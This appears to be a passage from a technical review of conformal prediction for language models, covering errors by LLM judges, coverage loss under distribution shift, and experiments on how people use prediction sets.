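Free text complicates this because the judge gives several verdicts per prompt. In a claim filter, random errors still tend to make the threshold stricter. If an answer has ten true claims and the judge independently rejects each with 5% probability, about 40% of such answers will have at least one true claim labeled false, and that claim may well have a high score, which pushes the threshold up.

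Sampled sets are more vulnerable to judge errors because the judge can make a mistake on each answer, so the reassuring results from image labels don't carry over. Suppose all 20 answers to a prompt are wrong, and the judge accepts each with 5% probability. If its errors are independent, it accepts at least one 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). Calibration then counts many prompts with no correct answer in the sample as successes, and true coverage can fall well below the target.

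### Errors shared with the generator

The problem is more serious when the judge makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer. In the earlier claim-filter example, the answer had a safe threshold of 0.70 because its only false claim was that Lord Byron wrote the preface to *Frankenstein*. If the judge marks that claim as true, the safe threshold drops to zero. Enough of these mistakes in the calibration set would make the overall threshold too low. A test with the same judge would not reveal this, because the judge would approve the same kinds of false claims in the test answers.

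*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs of models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random choices. On another with 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

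Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the others. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company, because the judge marked shared errors as right. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which were right on questions the judge got wrong. A judge with a reliable reference answer should do better, so these results are most relevant to judges that rely on their own knowledge.

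Newer models also share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.6% of pairs. On average, any two of these judges were both wrong on about 5% of pairs, 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. So when one judge was wrong, a given second judge was also wrong about 60% of the time.

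The errors may not be specific to language models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automatic judge and found that the language models also made nearly all of the errors that the other judge made confidently. Shared training is one possible reason, but all the judges may also have applied the grading rules too literally, and the human raters disagreed on some items.

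None of these studies measured how often a judge marks false claims in a conformal calibration set as correct. The closest measurement is the test of database queries described earlier, where experts found that 17% to 20% of answers were wrong in systems calibrated to allow at most 10%. That judge compared query results and was not a language model, so the gap shows how much a lenient judge can raise the error rate but not how common shared errors are.

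### Estimating the judge's error rates

The simplest repair is to calibrate at a lower error level. If the judge wrongly accepts at most 8% of sets, calibrating to 98% coverage according to the judge gives at least 90% true coverage. Einbinder and colleagues give a general version for label noise of limited size, although their printed formula adds the noise to the error level when it should subtract it. They doubt the correction is practical, because the size of the noise is hard to estimate. The correction also cannot guarantee 90% coverage if the judge wrongly accepts more than 10% of sets.

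Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate the judge's errors from a small set of outputs with human labels. They need two rates: the catch rate t, which is the share of wrong outputs that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate f, which is the share of right outputs that it flags. The judge then flags this share of all outputs:

f + (t − f) × true error rate

Suppose people label 200 outputs and find 20 wrong. The judge flags 16 of these 20 and nine of the 180 right ones, so t is 80% and f is 5%. At a true error rate of 10%, the judge would flag 12.5% of outputs. But t and f are estimates, so the test adds a margin for chance. If the judge also labels 10,000 further outputs, the system passes at 95% confidence only if the judge flags fewer than 9.6% of them, which corresponds to an estimated true error rate of about 6%. If t and f were known exactly, an estimated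 rate of 9.3% would be low enough to pass. *Noisy but Valid* calls this difference the "oracle gap".

The method assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the small and large sets, and that the human labels are correct. Its margin uses a normal approximation, which is rough when people have labeled only 20 outputs as wrong. If the judge is poor enough, testing with the human labels alone works better.

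The method tests a system that is already fixed. A user could apply it to each candidate threshold, as in learn-then-test, but the judge's error rates may change with the threshold. A judge might catch 90% of all false claims but only half of those that pass a strict filter, because the false claims that pass are those to which the generator assigned the highest confidence. The human labels should therefore come from outputs that the system would return.

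### Prediction-powered estimates

Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average verdict without modelling the two error rates separately. It averages the judge's verdicts on the large set, then adds the average difference between human and judge verdicts on the small one, much like the correction for synthetic labels described earlier. If the judge flags 8% of the large set and 7% of the small set, and people find 10% of the small set wrong, the corrected error rate is 8% + (10% − 7%) = 11%. The small set has to be a random sample of the same outputs.

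Prediction-powered estimation helps only if the judge is fairly accurate. With 200 human labels and a true error rate near 10%, an estimate from the human labels alone has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. If the judge disagrees with the human labels on 5% of outputs, the prediction-powered estimate reduces the standard error to 1.6 points. At around 9% disagreement, the simple version of the method is no more precise than using the human labels alone.

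Feng, Shen and colleagues found that prediction-powered methods had more statistical power than their own test. They argue that their method is still useful because it shows what kinds of errors a judge makes, which can help users choose between judges.

### Corrections for noisy labels

Another group of methods uses a model of how labels go wrong. *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) describes one for classification, where a random label replaces the true one with probability β. For any threshold,

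share of noisy labels covered = (1−β) × true coverage + β × (average set size / number of classes).

With ten classes, β = 0.1 and an average set of two classes, 90% true coverage corresponds to covering 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 83%, of the noisy labels. The user can therefore calibrate to 83% coverage of the noisy labels instead of 90% and get smaller sets. In *A Conformal Prediction Score that is Robust to Label Noise*, Penso and Goldberger (2024) estimate the noise-free score from noisy labels and a known noise level. On medical images, their sets were much smaller than those of earlier methods and kept the required coverage.

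*Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) also aims to remove the excess caution that random errors cause. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the idea to thresholds updated as new data arrive, but only for uniform noise with a known rate. A judge of free text is unlikely to meet that condition. If its errors are mostly false acceptances, a correction designed for uniform noise could loosen a threshold that is already too loose.

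### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

Lee and colleagues designed their selective generation method partly to replace exact match, which made the system abstain so often that the guarantee was of little use. An entailment classifier labels the examples that people have not, and calibration limits how often it wrongly approves an answer. If the error rate is 6% according to the classifier's labels, and the classifier wrongly approves at most 3% of answers, the final limit on the error rate has to be around 9%, plus a margin for sampling.

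The proof requires independent examples and correct human labels. It also assumes that whether an example has a human label is unrelated to its content. If annotators skip the hard cases, the classifier's measured error rate will be too low.

A user can also combine several judges. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) compared using only the most accurate judges with using all of them, after calibrating the combined verdicts against trusted labels. Log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, was about half as high for the full panel of 174 judges as for the best five on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of response pairs. Weak judges can help because their disagreement marks difficult cases, and because calibration can reverse the votes of a judge that is usually wrong.

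Li's theory assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the right answer, but Hossain and colleagues found that they were correlated. They made a panel of ten judges by giving each of five open models two different prompts. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the panel provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one of them alone. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to identify shared errors before relying on a vote.

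## What happens when prompts differ from the calibration data

The proofs so far assume that new prompts are exchangeable with the calibration data. In practice, topics change, companies update their models, and people ask questions unlike any in the calibration set. Coverage can then fall well below its target while the outputs look the same as before.

### What a 90% guarantee promises

Suppose a company draws calibration prompts at random from its users' questions, has a judge mark the outputs and sets a threshold for 90% coverage. It then runs the system on one more question drawn from the same source. If the company repeated this many times, with a new calibration set and a new question each time, the output would pass the judge's test in at least 90% of the repetitions.

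The 90% guarantee is an average across questions and users. A reader can't use it to tell whether the sampled set for "Who wrote the preface to *Frankenstein*?" contains a right answer. Someone who asks only about obscure novels could see failures half the time while most other users see almost none. The guarantee applies next month only if next month's questions, model and judge match those behind the calibration data.

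### A changed mix of prompts

Coverage can fall even if the system handles each kind of prompt exactly as well as before. Suppose coverage is 95% on easy prompts and 45% on hard ones:

| Share of easy prompts | Share of hard prompts | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 70% | 30% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% |
| 0% | 100% | 45% |

If 90% of calibration prompts are easy, and coverage is 95% on easy prompts and 45% on hard ones, overall coverage meets a 90% target. If half the prompts in use are hard, the same model and threshold give coverage of 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45%, or 70%. Separate 90% guarantees for easy and hard prompts would prevent this drop, because any mix of the two groups would then have 90% coverage. These guarantees protect only against changes in the proportions of groups that the user named beforehand.

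### Where shifts come from

New topics are the most obvious source of distribution shift. In the multiple-choice tests by Kumar and colleagues, a threshold calibrated on one exam subject sometimes gave too little coverage on another. New phrasing can also reduce coverage, even when the meaning stays the same.

Conversations add a further problem because each prompt depends on the earlier answers. Suppose a system gives a wrong answer to at most 10% of prompts and otherwise answers correctly or abstains. If a user asks a question in five different wordings, and each attempt independently has a 10% chance of a wrong answer, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. Treating a whole conversation as one calibration example would avoid this, but the judge would then have to grade whole conversations.

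Some users also look for weak spots. If a user notices that the system struggles with hard prompts and sends only those, the last row of the table applies.

Even when the prompts stay the same, the company can change how it runs the model. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied changes in quantization, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, and temperature, which controls how strongly the model favours its most likely tokens.

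Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 50%, 28%, 17% and 5%. Halving the temperature squares these numbers and rescales them, which gives about 69%, 22%, 8% and 1%. With a threshold of 0.85, the set includes every option with a probability of at least 15%, so it shrinks from three options to two. The lower temperature adds no information about which option is right, but the set now misses the right answer if it was the third option.

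They tested eight small models with 12 combinations of quantization and temperature. The table shows average coverage when the model ran with 4-bit quantization and a temperature of 0.5, with a 90% target:

| Task | Calibrated on the same settings | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting | Calibrated on all settings mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 90% | 64% | 51% | 69% |
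| Common-sense questions | 91% | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Sorting encyclopedia entries | 90% | 86% | 83% | 87% |

Low temperature was the hardest case. When Doula and Mühlhäuser averaged over four temperatures in use, mismatched calibration gave 84% coverage on MMLU-Pro instead of 64%. On the encyclopedia task, the worst-case figure in this comparison ranged from 22% to 89% across models. Nine of the 11 other settings in the table differ in temperature, so these averages don't show how much damage quantization alone does.

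Using the highest of the 12 thresholds brought coverage back to the target in nearly all cases, but it made the prediction sets larger. This fix takes little extra work for multiple-choice questions because the same answer key applies to every setting. In free text, each setting produces different answers, so the judge would have to mark them all.

### How far coverage can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. "The set contains a right answer" is one such event, so for any fixed threshold its probability can change by at most this distance. With independent examples, this gives

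coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − TV,

where TV is the distance between the calibration distribution and the distribution in use.

In the earlier example, the share of hard prompts rose from 10% to 50%, so the distance between the two mixes is 0.4. The bound allows coverage to fall from 90% to 50%, though coverage fell only to 70%. The bound would be exact if the system covered every easy prompt and no hard ones.

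*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general bound that allows every calibration example to come from a different distribution. It also shows that only the distance between the *scores* matters, which can be much smaller than the distance between the prompts. If users start writing in a different style but the scores keep the same distribution, coverage doesn't change. In the example, suppose the distance between the scores for easy and hard prompts is 0.5. The distance between the two mixes of scores is then 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the bound gives the true figure of 70%.

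A user can rarely calculate either distance because both depend on the scores of correct answers, which nobody has marked for the new prompts. A user with enough marked outputs to estimate the distance could measure coverage directly. Comparing only the prompts misses changes in the correct answers, such as when a country gets a new prime minister. It also can't show that a shift is small, only that it is large. If a classifier can tell old prompts from new ones 70% of the time in an equal mix, the distance between the two prompt distributions is at least 0.4, but if it can't tell them apart, the classifier might just be weak.

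### Stress tests of claim filters

Chen and colleagues tested how claim filters behave when the calibration data don't match the test data. In their main comparison, Qwen3-4B generated the test answers. They calibrated the filter either on other answers from the same model or on the GPT-4 answers that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand.

With the GPT-4 calibration data, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high. The drop was largest on mathematics. Some entailment-based scores still met the target but kept far fewer true claims, and a different set of scores failed when another model wrote the answers. The test changed several conditions at once. GPT-4 had answered without a reference text and people had labelled its claims, whereas Qwen3-4B had a reference text and GPT-5-nano labelled its claims.

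In another experiment, the researchers replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with plausible false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote the false claims, and the researchers kept only those that a model classified as something it might have written. Factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose.

The drop can be so steep because the output passes only if the filter catches every false claim. Suppose it catches each inserted false claim with 90% probability, independently of the others. It then removes all false claims 90% of the time when there is one, but only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time when there are five. A very strict target could raise factuality again, but the filter then deleted many more true claims.

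They also inserted false claims into the calibration answers, while keeping the share in the test answers at 25%. With only 10% in the calibration answers, factuality stayed far below the target. With 25%, it returned to the target, but many more outputs were empty. Matching the data made the threshold account for the filter's errors, but it didn't make the claim score any better at identifying false claims.

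The inserted claims were harder to detect than many natural errors would be, so the drop may be smaller in ordinary use. The calibration data must still match the data the method is used on. A user preparing for such errors would have to guess how common they will be, and if the guess is too low, the method will miss its target.

### What each remedy needs

No remedy works without some information about the new prompts or outputs:

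| Remedy | What the user must know or observe |
|---|---|
| Weighting by similarity | Unlabelled prompts from the new source |
| Nearest-neighbour weighting | Labelled examples that resemble the new prompt |
| Online adjustment | A reliable verdict after each output |
| Declining unfamiliar prompts | A measure that shows when the calibration set doesn't apply |
| Recalibration | New verdicts on outputs from the current system |

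### Weighting by similarity

If hard prompts make up 10% of the calibration set but 50% of the prompts in use, the user can give each hard calibration prompt a weight of 50/10 = 5 and each easy one a weight of 50/90 ≈ 0.56. The threshold is then the lowest score with at least 90% of the total weight at or below it. The total includes the new prompt's own weight, which is counted as if its score were infinite.

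This restores the guarantee if the weights are exact and the shift affects only the prompts. A given prompt must still have the same right answers and the same scores as before. Weighting also makes the calibration set effectively smaller. Its effective size is

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

For 100 prompts with the weights above, this is 100²/278, or about 36.

Real prompts don't come labelled "easy" and "hard", so the weights have to be estimated, usually by training a classifier to tell calibration prompts from new ones and giving more weight to calibration prompts that resemble the new ones. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* tests this on a claim filter for medical questions, with mostly easy questions in the calibration set and hard ones in the test set. Weighting moved coverage within groups closer to the target and kept a similar share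 of the claims. The test favoured the method, because the paper used a measure of agreement between samples to separate easy from hard questions, and the classifier's inputs included similar statistics.

With thousands of possible topics, a classifier may give a new prompt a weight so large that the set has to include every answer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, address this in four steps:

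1. Turn the calibration prompts and a batch of unlabelled new prompts into embeddings.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two groups of embeddings apart, and use it to weight the calibration prompts.
3. Replace the new prompt's own weight with the largest weight of any calibration prompt.
4. Compute one weighted threshold and use it for the whole batch.

One study tested a new method on multiple-choice questions from 17 MMLU subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another. This gave 272 ordered pairs of subjects for each of 16 open models. With ordinary calibration and a 90% coverage target, every model's coverage fell well short on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half of them. The new method raised every model's median coverage and made large shortfalls less common, but some shortfalls remained. The prediction sets grew only modestly.

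Part of the gain may come from extra caution rather than from similarity. With an effective calibration size of 100, the third step reserves between 1% and 9% of the total weight for an infinite score. At 9%, the threshold has to cover about 99% of the remaining weight to reach a 90% target, even if the classifier's weights are useless. Lin and colleagues argue that the method does more than enlarge every set, because coverage rose most where ordinary calibration had failed worst and barely changed where it had worked. However, larger shifts also tend to make the weights more uneven, which increases the reserve.

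The theorem subtracts a penalty from 90%, based on the distance between the scores of the calibration prompts and those of the new prompts. The penalty is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar scores, but the user can't confirm that they do without labels. Lin and colleagues note that open-ended generation would require new scores and new ways to evaluate the results.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, show that certification depends heavily on knowing the exact weights. Their system must either answer at least a set share of the new prompts while keeping the error rate among its answers below a limit, or refuse to certify. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified 583 when it knew the exact weights but only eight when it had to estimate them. No certificate was wrong in either case. A less careful plug-in method violated its guarantees in 662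 settings.

If the user knows only an upper limit on the weights, provably no method can match the performance of exact weights across all possible shifts, however large the samples. When Liu and colleagues calibrated their method on questions about Wikipedia passages and applied it to questions about news articles, it issued no certificate. A later check suggested that the required share of answers could not be achieved at the error limits tested.

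### Nearest neighbours and recent data

Barber and colleagues take another approach, in which the user fixes the weights beforehand. For data that drift over time, each example might get 0.99 times the weight of the next one, so an example from 100 steps ago has a weight of 0.37. The loss of coverage is then at most

(sum of w_i × d_i) / (1 + sum of w_i),

where w_i is the weight of calibration example i, and d_i measures how much the distribution of the data changes when example i and the new example trade places. Small weights on outdated examples keep the loss small. If nothing has drifted, all the distances are zero and the full guarantee holds. On Australian electricity data, ordinary conformal prediction fell far below 90% coverage for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed near the target.

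Recent examples are a poor guide if the topic changes from one prompt to the next. Ulmer and colleagues instead use a token-level method that gives weight to the calibration tokens whose internal states are nearest to the current one. To simulate a shift, they added random noise to the model's internal states. In open text generation, ordinary nucleus sampling lost coverage as the noise increased. Conformal nucleus sampling kept its coverage, again by returning almost the whole vocabulary. The nearest-neighbour sets grew with the noise, and their coverage stayed close to the target.

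Random noise is a convenient test because the correct next token remains known, but it does not resemble a new subject or a change in the facts. Nearest neighbours can also be far away. If the calibration data contain no legal questions, the 100 examples nearest to a legal question are all about other subjects. Ulmer and colleagues recommend checking coverage on sensitive inputs before using the method.

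### Adjusting the threshold during use

Online methods start with a threshold and correct it after each prompt. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) describes the standard rule for prediction sets, with a step size η:

- after a miss, raise the threshold by η(1−α);
- after a success, lower it by ηα.

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a miss raises the threshold by 0.09 and a success lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one prompt in ten is a miss. If harder prompts push the miss rate to 30%, the threshold at first rises by an average of 0.02 per prompt, and the sets grow until the miss rate is back to about 10%.

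Adding up all the changes gives an exact result for any sequence of prompts:

average miss rate − α = (final threshold − initial threshold) / (η × number of prompts)

If the threshold moves from 0.50 to 0.80 over 1,000 prompts, the average miss rate is 10% + 0.3/100, or 10.3%. The prompts don't have to be exchangeable, but the threshold has to stay within a limited range. It stays in range if a high enough threshold always produces a success, for example by returning every possible answer. If the system can only return answers it has sampled, and they are all wrong, the threshold can keep rising without reducing the misses.

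The result concerns an average over time, so very cautious answers about films could offset a run of failures on medical questions a week earlier.

Online adjustment also requires the correct answer after each prompt, whereas a real system might only get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers it gives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) presents an abstention method for this situation. The method picks a threshold at random from a list for each prompt, and lowers the chance of picking thresholds that lead to errors or needless abstentions.

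The method can use one user reaction to update many thresholds. Suppose the model's confidence in an answer is 0.7, the chosen threshold is 0.5, and the user gives a thumbs-down. The system would have returned the same answer at every threshold up to 0.7, so the method updates them all. At any threshold above 0.7, such as 0.8, the system would have abstained and received no feedback on whether the withheld answer was right.

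The method limits the number of wrong answers beyond what α allows, and this limit grows roughly with the square root of the number of prompts. Suppose the limit is 100 for 10,000 prompts. If the system answers 5,000 of them, the error rate among its answers can exceed α by at most 2 percentage points. If it answers only 500, the error rate can exceed α by up to 20 points.

The proof covers users who choose each question in response to earlier answers, as long as they can't see which threshold the system will pick next. Lee and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 on question answering and simulated conversations, including shifting and adversarial prompts, and report that it controlled the error rate. The guarantee depends on accurate feedback, but someone who asks who wrote the preface to *Frankenstein* usually doesn't know and may well approve a fluent wrong answer.

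### Declining unfamiliar prompts

A system can also refuse prompts that look unlike the calibration data. The robot-instruction filter described earlier used embeddings for this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, use the model's uncertainty, measured by predictive entropy. They compute

p = (1 + number of calibration prompts with at least as much uncertainty) / (N + 1),

where N is the number of calibration prompts, and decline the prompt if p is too low. With 99 calibration prompts, of which two are at least as uncertain as the new one, p is 3/100. A system with a cutoff of 5% would decline.

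In one test, Llama-3.1-8B was calibrated on psychology questions from MMLU-Pro, and the resulting threshold was applied to 13 other subjects. The target was a miss rate of at most 28%. Most subjects exceeded it, and mathematics reached 83%. After filtering, the miss rate in mathematics was 15%.

The 15% applies only to the questions that passed the filter. If the prediction sets were otherwise the same, only 17% of the mathematics questions had a right answer in their set before filtering. At most a fifth of the questions (0.17/0.85) can therefore have passed if 85% of those that passed had a right answer in their set. The filter would then have worked mainly by rejecting most of the mathematics questions, which may be the right response but is of little help to someone who needs the answer.

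A stricter version counts a calibration prompt only if its prediction set contained the right answer. Wang and colleagues report that this kept miss rates within the target across subjects, and that most were zero. Neither version can detect an unfamiliar prompt on which the model is confidently wrong, because the model's uncertainty is then low.

### Calibrating again

The most direct remedy is to collect new prompts, run them through the current system and have the judge mark the outputs. This handles new topics, new facts and new model settings at once, without an estimate of the shift. However, it takes as much work as the original calibration, and the new threshold is valid only while conditions stay as they were when the user collected the prompts.

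A smaller spot check can show when recalibration is due. If coverage is still 90%, a random sample of 100 recent outputs has only a 4% chance of containing 16 or more failures. If coverage has dropped to 70%, the sample will almost certainly contain that many. The same check would detect a drop to 85% less than half the time. The sample has to be random because user complaints overrepresent failures that people can recognise and leave out the convincing ones.

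## Experiments with people shown prediction sets

A set of five labels may contain the right one 90% of the time, but a person who has to act must still choose one, and the conformal guarantee doesn't cover that choice. A valid set helps only if people recognise the right answer in it, and it helps more if they also know when to look outside it.

### Sets of varying size against sets of three

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a preregistered randomised trial, which means that they published their plan before collecting data and assigned people to groups by chance. The main experiment had 450 participants, recruited online. Each did one of three tasks:

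- name the object in a photograph that appeared for 0.22 seconds, from 20 options;
- choose the emotion in a Reddit comment, from 10 options;
- say what kind of thing a highlighted name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to, such as an athlete or a company, from 20 options.

On each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 saw the model's three most likely labels, and 50 saw a conformal set. Everyone could choose any label, including those outside the set. To make the comparison fair, the researchers measured how often the top three labels contained the right one and used this rate as the coverage target for the conformal sets. Both groups that had help saw this rate on the screen, and everyone saw the correct answer after each response.

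The last two columns of the table give effect sizes, which are differences in average accuracy divided by the standard deviation between people:

| Task | Model's top answer right | Top three contain right label | Conformal set contains right label | Average conformal set | Gain over top three | Gain over no help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83% | 95% | 94% | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Emotions | 67% | 94% | 92% | 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
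| Names | 91% | 98% | 98% | 1.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

All six gains were statistically significant. On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people who saw the top three labels. The sets did not consistently make people faster. They made people clearly faster on the name task, but on the emotion task the group without help had the fastest average time.

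Cresswell and colleagues credit the gain in accuracy to conformal sets being smaller on average and to their size showing how uncertain the model is. The trial can't separate these two effects. A simpler possible explanation is that a conformal set with a single label reveals the model's top answer. People who saw three labels couldn't tell which was the top answer, because neither display ranked the labels or gave probabilities. People gained most from the single-label sets. No group saw only the model's top answer, or its probabilities, so the trial doesn't show that conformal sets are better than either.

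A follow-up that was not preregistered fits this account. Another 50 people did the emotion task with conformal sets that had the same coverage target but averaged 2.8 labels instead of 2.5. Their accuracy was 56.9%. They did about as well as the first group on sets of the same size, but they saw fewer single-label sets.

On two of the three tasks, the model alone was more accurate than people with its help. Its top answer was right on 67% of the emotion questions, eight percentage points more than people achieved with conformal sets. On the object task, people were more accurate than the model with or without its help. For some objects the model was bad at recognizing, such as batteries and blankets, the sets tended to make people less accurate than those who worked alone.

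People shown conformal sets chose a label from the set about as often as the set was supposed to contain the correct label, for example 92% of the time on the emotion task. This match doesn't show that people rejected the set when it was wrong, because someone could choose a label outside the set on 8% of questions even though the set contained the correct label on those questions.

### Allowing only labels in the set

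One way to stop people from choosing labels outside a good prediction set is to forbid it. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested this with 2,751 people who sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories. People working without help were right 76% of the time, and the classifier was right 85% of the time. In the strict version of the system, people had to choose a label from the conformal set. The lenient version also had an "Other" option that let them pick any label. Both versions let people choose any label if the set was empty.

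People were more accurate with the strict version across the whole range of competitive error levels. This is surprising, because anyone restricted to a set that lacks the right label is bound to be wrong. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by comparing two counts from the lenient version. Cases where people gave the right answer although the set lacked it were less common than cases where they gave a wrong answer although the set contained the right one. But the second count includes wrong choices from within the set, which the strict version would not prevent, so the comparison overstates how much accuracy people lose when they are free to choose outside the set.

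The researchers also question fixing the error level in advance. A low error level gives large sets that leave most of the choosing to the person, while a high one gives small sets that often omit the right label. The best level is the one at which people are most accurate, and finding it requires testing many levels on people. To reduce the number of tests, the researchers assume that someone who picks the right label from a set would also pick it from any smaller set that still contains it. They also assume that someone who fails with a set that contains the right label would fail with any larger one. Each response therefore gives evidence about many error levels.

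On average, the data support this assumption. Except on easy images, people were more accurate with smaller sets, as long as the set contained the right label. Nobody can check the assumption for an individual, because that would require showing the same person the same image with two different sets, without the first viewing affecting the second.

### People who would have been right alone

Requiring people to choose from a prediction set can exclude the right answer they would have given alone. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm as a case where a person would have been right alone but is wrong with the system. Under the assumption above, this happens exactly when the person would have been right alone and the set lacks the right label. If the set lacks the right label for 10%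 of images, and people alone would have labelled 40% of those correctly, the harm rate is 4%.

A designer can therefore estimate the harm before anyone uses the system, using answers that people gave without help. The calibration rule is the same as for abstention, except that it counts harmed cases instead of wrong answers. With 199 images and a 5% limit on harm, a threshold qualifies if the sets leave out the correct label for at most nine of the images that people had labelled correctly on their own.

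In tests on the distorted photographs, every threshold that removed any labels caused some harm, and the most accurate thresholds exceeded a harm limit of 1%. If the assumption holds on average but not for each person, the method gives lower and upper limits on harm instead of an exact rate, and Straitouri and colleagues found that these limits were often far apart. Their analysis also treats all mistakes as equally bad, which would be hard to defend in medicine.

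### Unfamiliar images and simpler displays

The trial by Cresswell and colleagues didn't compare prediction sets with probabilities, but *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) did. It divided 600 people equally among four displays: no predictions, the model's top answer with its probability, the top ten answers with probabilities, and a conformal set without probabilities. Each person labelled 16 images and could search all 1,000 possible labels. Four of the images resembled the calibration data. The other 12 had heavy blur, frost or snow added, so the conformal guarantee didn't apply to them.

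The table shows estimated accuracy for some of the images. The researchers sorted images into easy and hard by how well the model did on them, and then by the size of the conformal set:

| Images | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, hard, smaller sets | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Altered, easy | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Altered, hard, smaller sets | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Altered, hard, larger sets | 41% | 30% | 51% |

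On easy altered images, the model's top answer was always right, so showing more answers only gave people more chances to choose a wrong one. The conformal sets were most useful on hard images. Without any predictions, people were right on 24% of the hard altered images whose conformal sets were smaller and 52% of those whose sets were larger. On the images with larger sets, people did no better with the conformal sets than without predictions, and they did worse when shown the top answer or the top ten.

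Conformal calibration may not have caused the gains on altered images. The sets for the hard altered images averaged 30 labels in one group and 91 in the other, and they contained the right label 90% of the time. The top ten labels included it only 60% of the time in the first group and 20% in the second. A fixed list of 50 labels might have done as well as the conformal sets, but no group saw one. The 90% coverage also depended partly on which images the researchers selected, and other selections gave about 80%.

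People often overlooked the right label when it was in the set they were shown. When they mislabelled a familiar image, the right label was in the set 60% of the time for people shown conformal sets and 80% of the time for people shown the top ten labels.

Over all 16 images, accuracy was 66% with conformal sets, 64% with the top ten, 63% with the top answer and 41% without help. Zhang and colleagues then asked people how much of their possible $8 they would pay to have the same display in another round. People offered an average of $1.78 for conformal sets, although the sets had raised earnings by only about $1. They overvalued the other two displays by similar amounts, so how much people like a display is a poor guide to how much it helps them.

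### The case for probabilities

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that these mixed results reflect a gap in the theory. (Hullman also co-wrote the image-labelling study.) Their central objection is that a set doesn't rank its members. Suppose a doctor looking at photographs of skin conditions must either refer each patient to a specialist or recommend treatment at home. An unnecessary referral has a cost of 5 and a missed melanoma has a cost of 100. Two patients have the same set, {psoriasis, melanoma}, but different probabilities of melanoma:

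| Probability of melanoma | Expected cost of home treatment | Expected cost of referral |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 4.85 |
| 40% | 40 | 3 |

If the probabilities are calibrated, so that melanoma is present in 3% of the cases given a 3% probability of it, a doctor who wants the lowest average loss should treat the first patient at home and refer the second. A doctor who saw only the prediction set would have no reason to treat them differently.

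A second objection is that coverage is an average and may not hold for the case at hand. Suppose that, before seeing the set, the doctor gives eczema a probability of 50%, psoriasis 33% and melanoma 17%. The set comes from a method with 95% coverage and contains only psoriasis and melanoma. A doctor who applies the 95% to this patient will cut the probability of eczema to 5%. But if sets containing just these two conditions include the right one only 75% of the time, the probability of eczema is 25%. Guarantees for groups named in advance would help only if they applied to such cases.

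Hullman and colleagues also find no single best way for an ordinary risk-neutral user to act on a set, which makes the set's value hard to predict. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) shows how much depends on the user by simulating two extremes, an expert who always recognises the right label if it is in the set and a guesser who picks from the set at random. With 90% coverage and five labels in every set, the expert would be right 90% of the time and the guesser 18%.

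Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that probabilities also have problems. Neural networks' probabilities are often miscalibrated, and the data needed to calibrate them fully grows exponentially with the number of classes. Even calibrated probabilities leave out information that the doctor has and the model lacks, such as what the patient said. People may also use probabilities badly, and a list of possibilities may prompt them to think more broadly. On the hard altered images, people did better with conformal sets than with ten labels and their probabilities, which were unreliable for those images.

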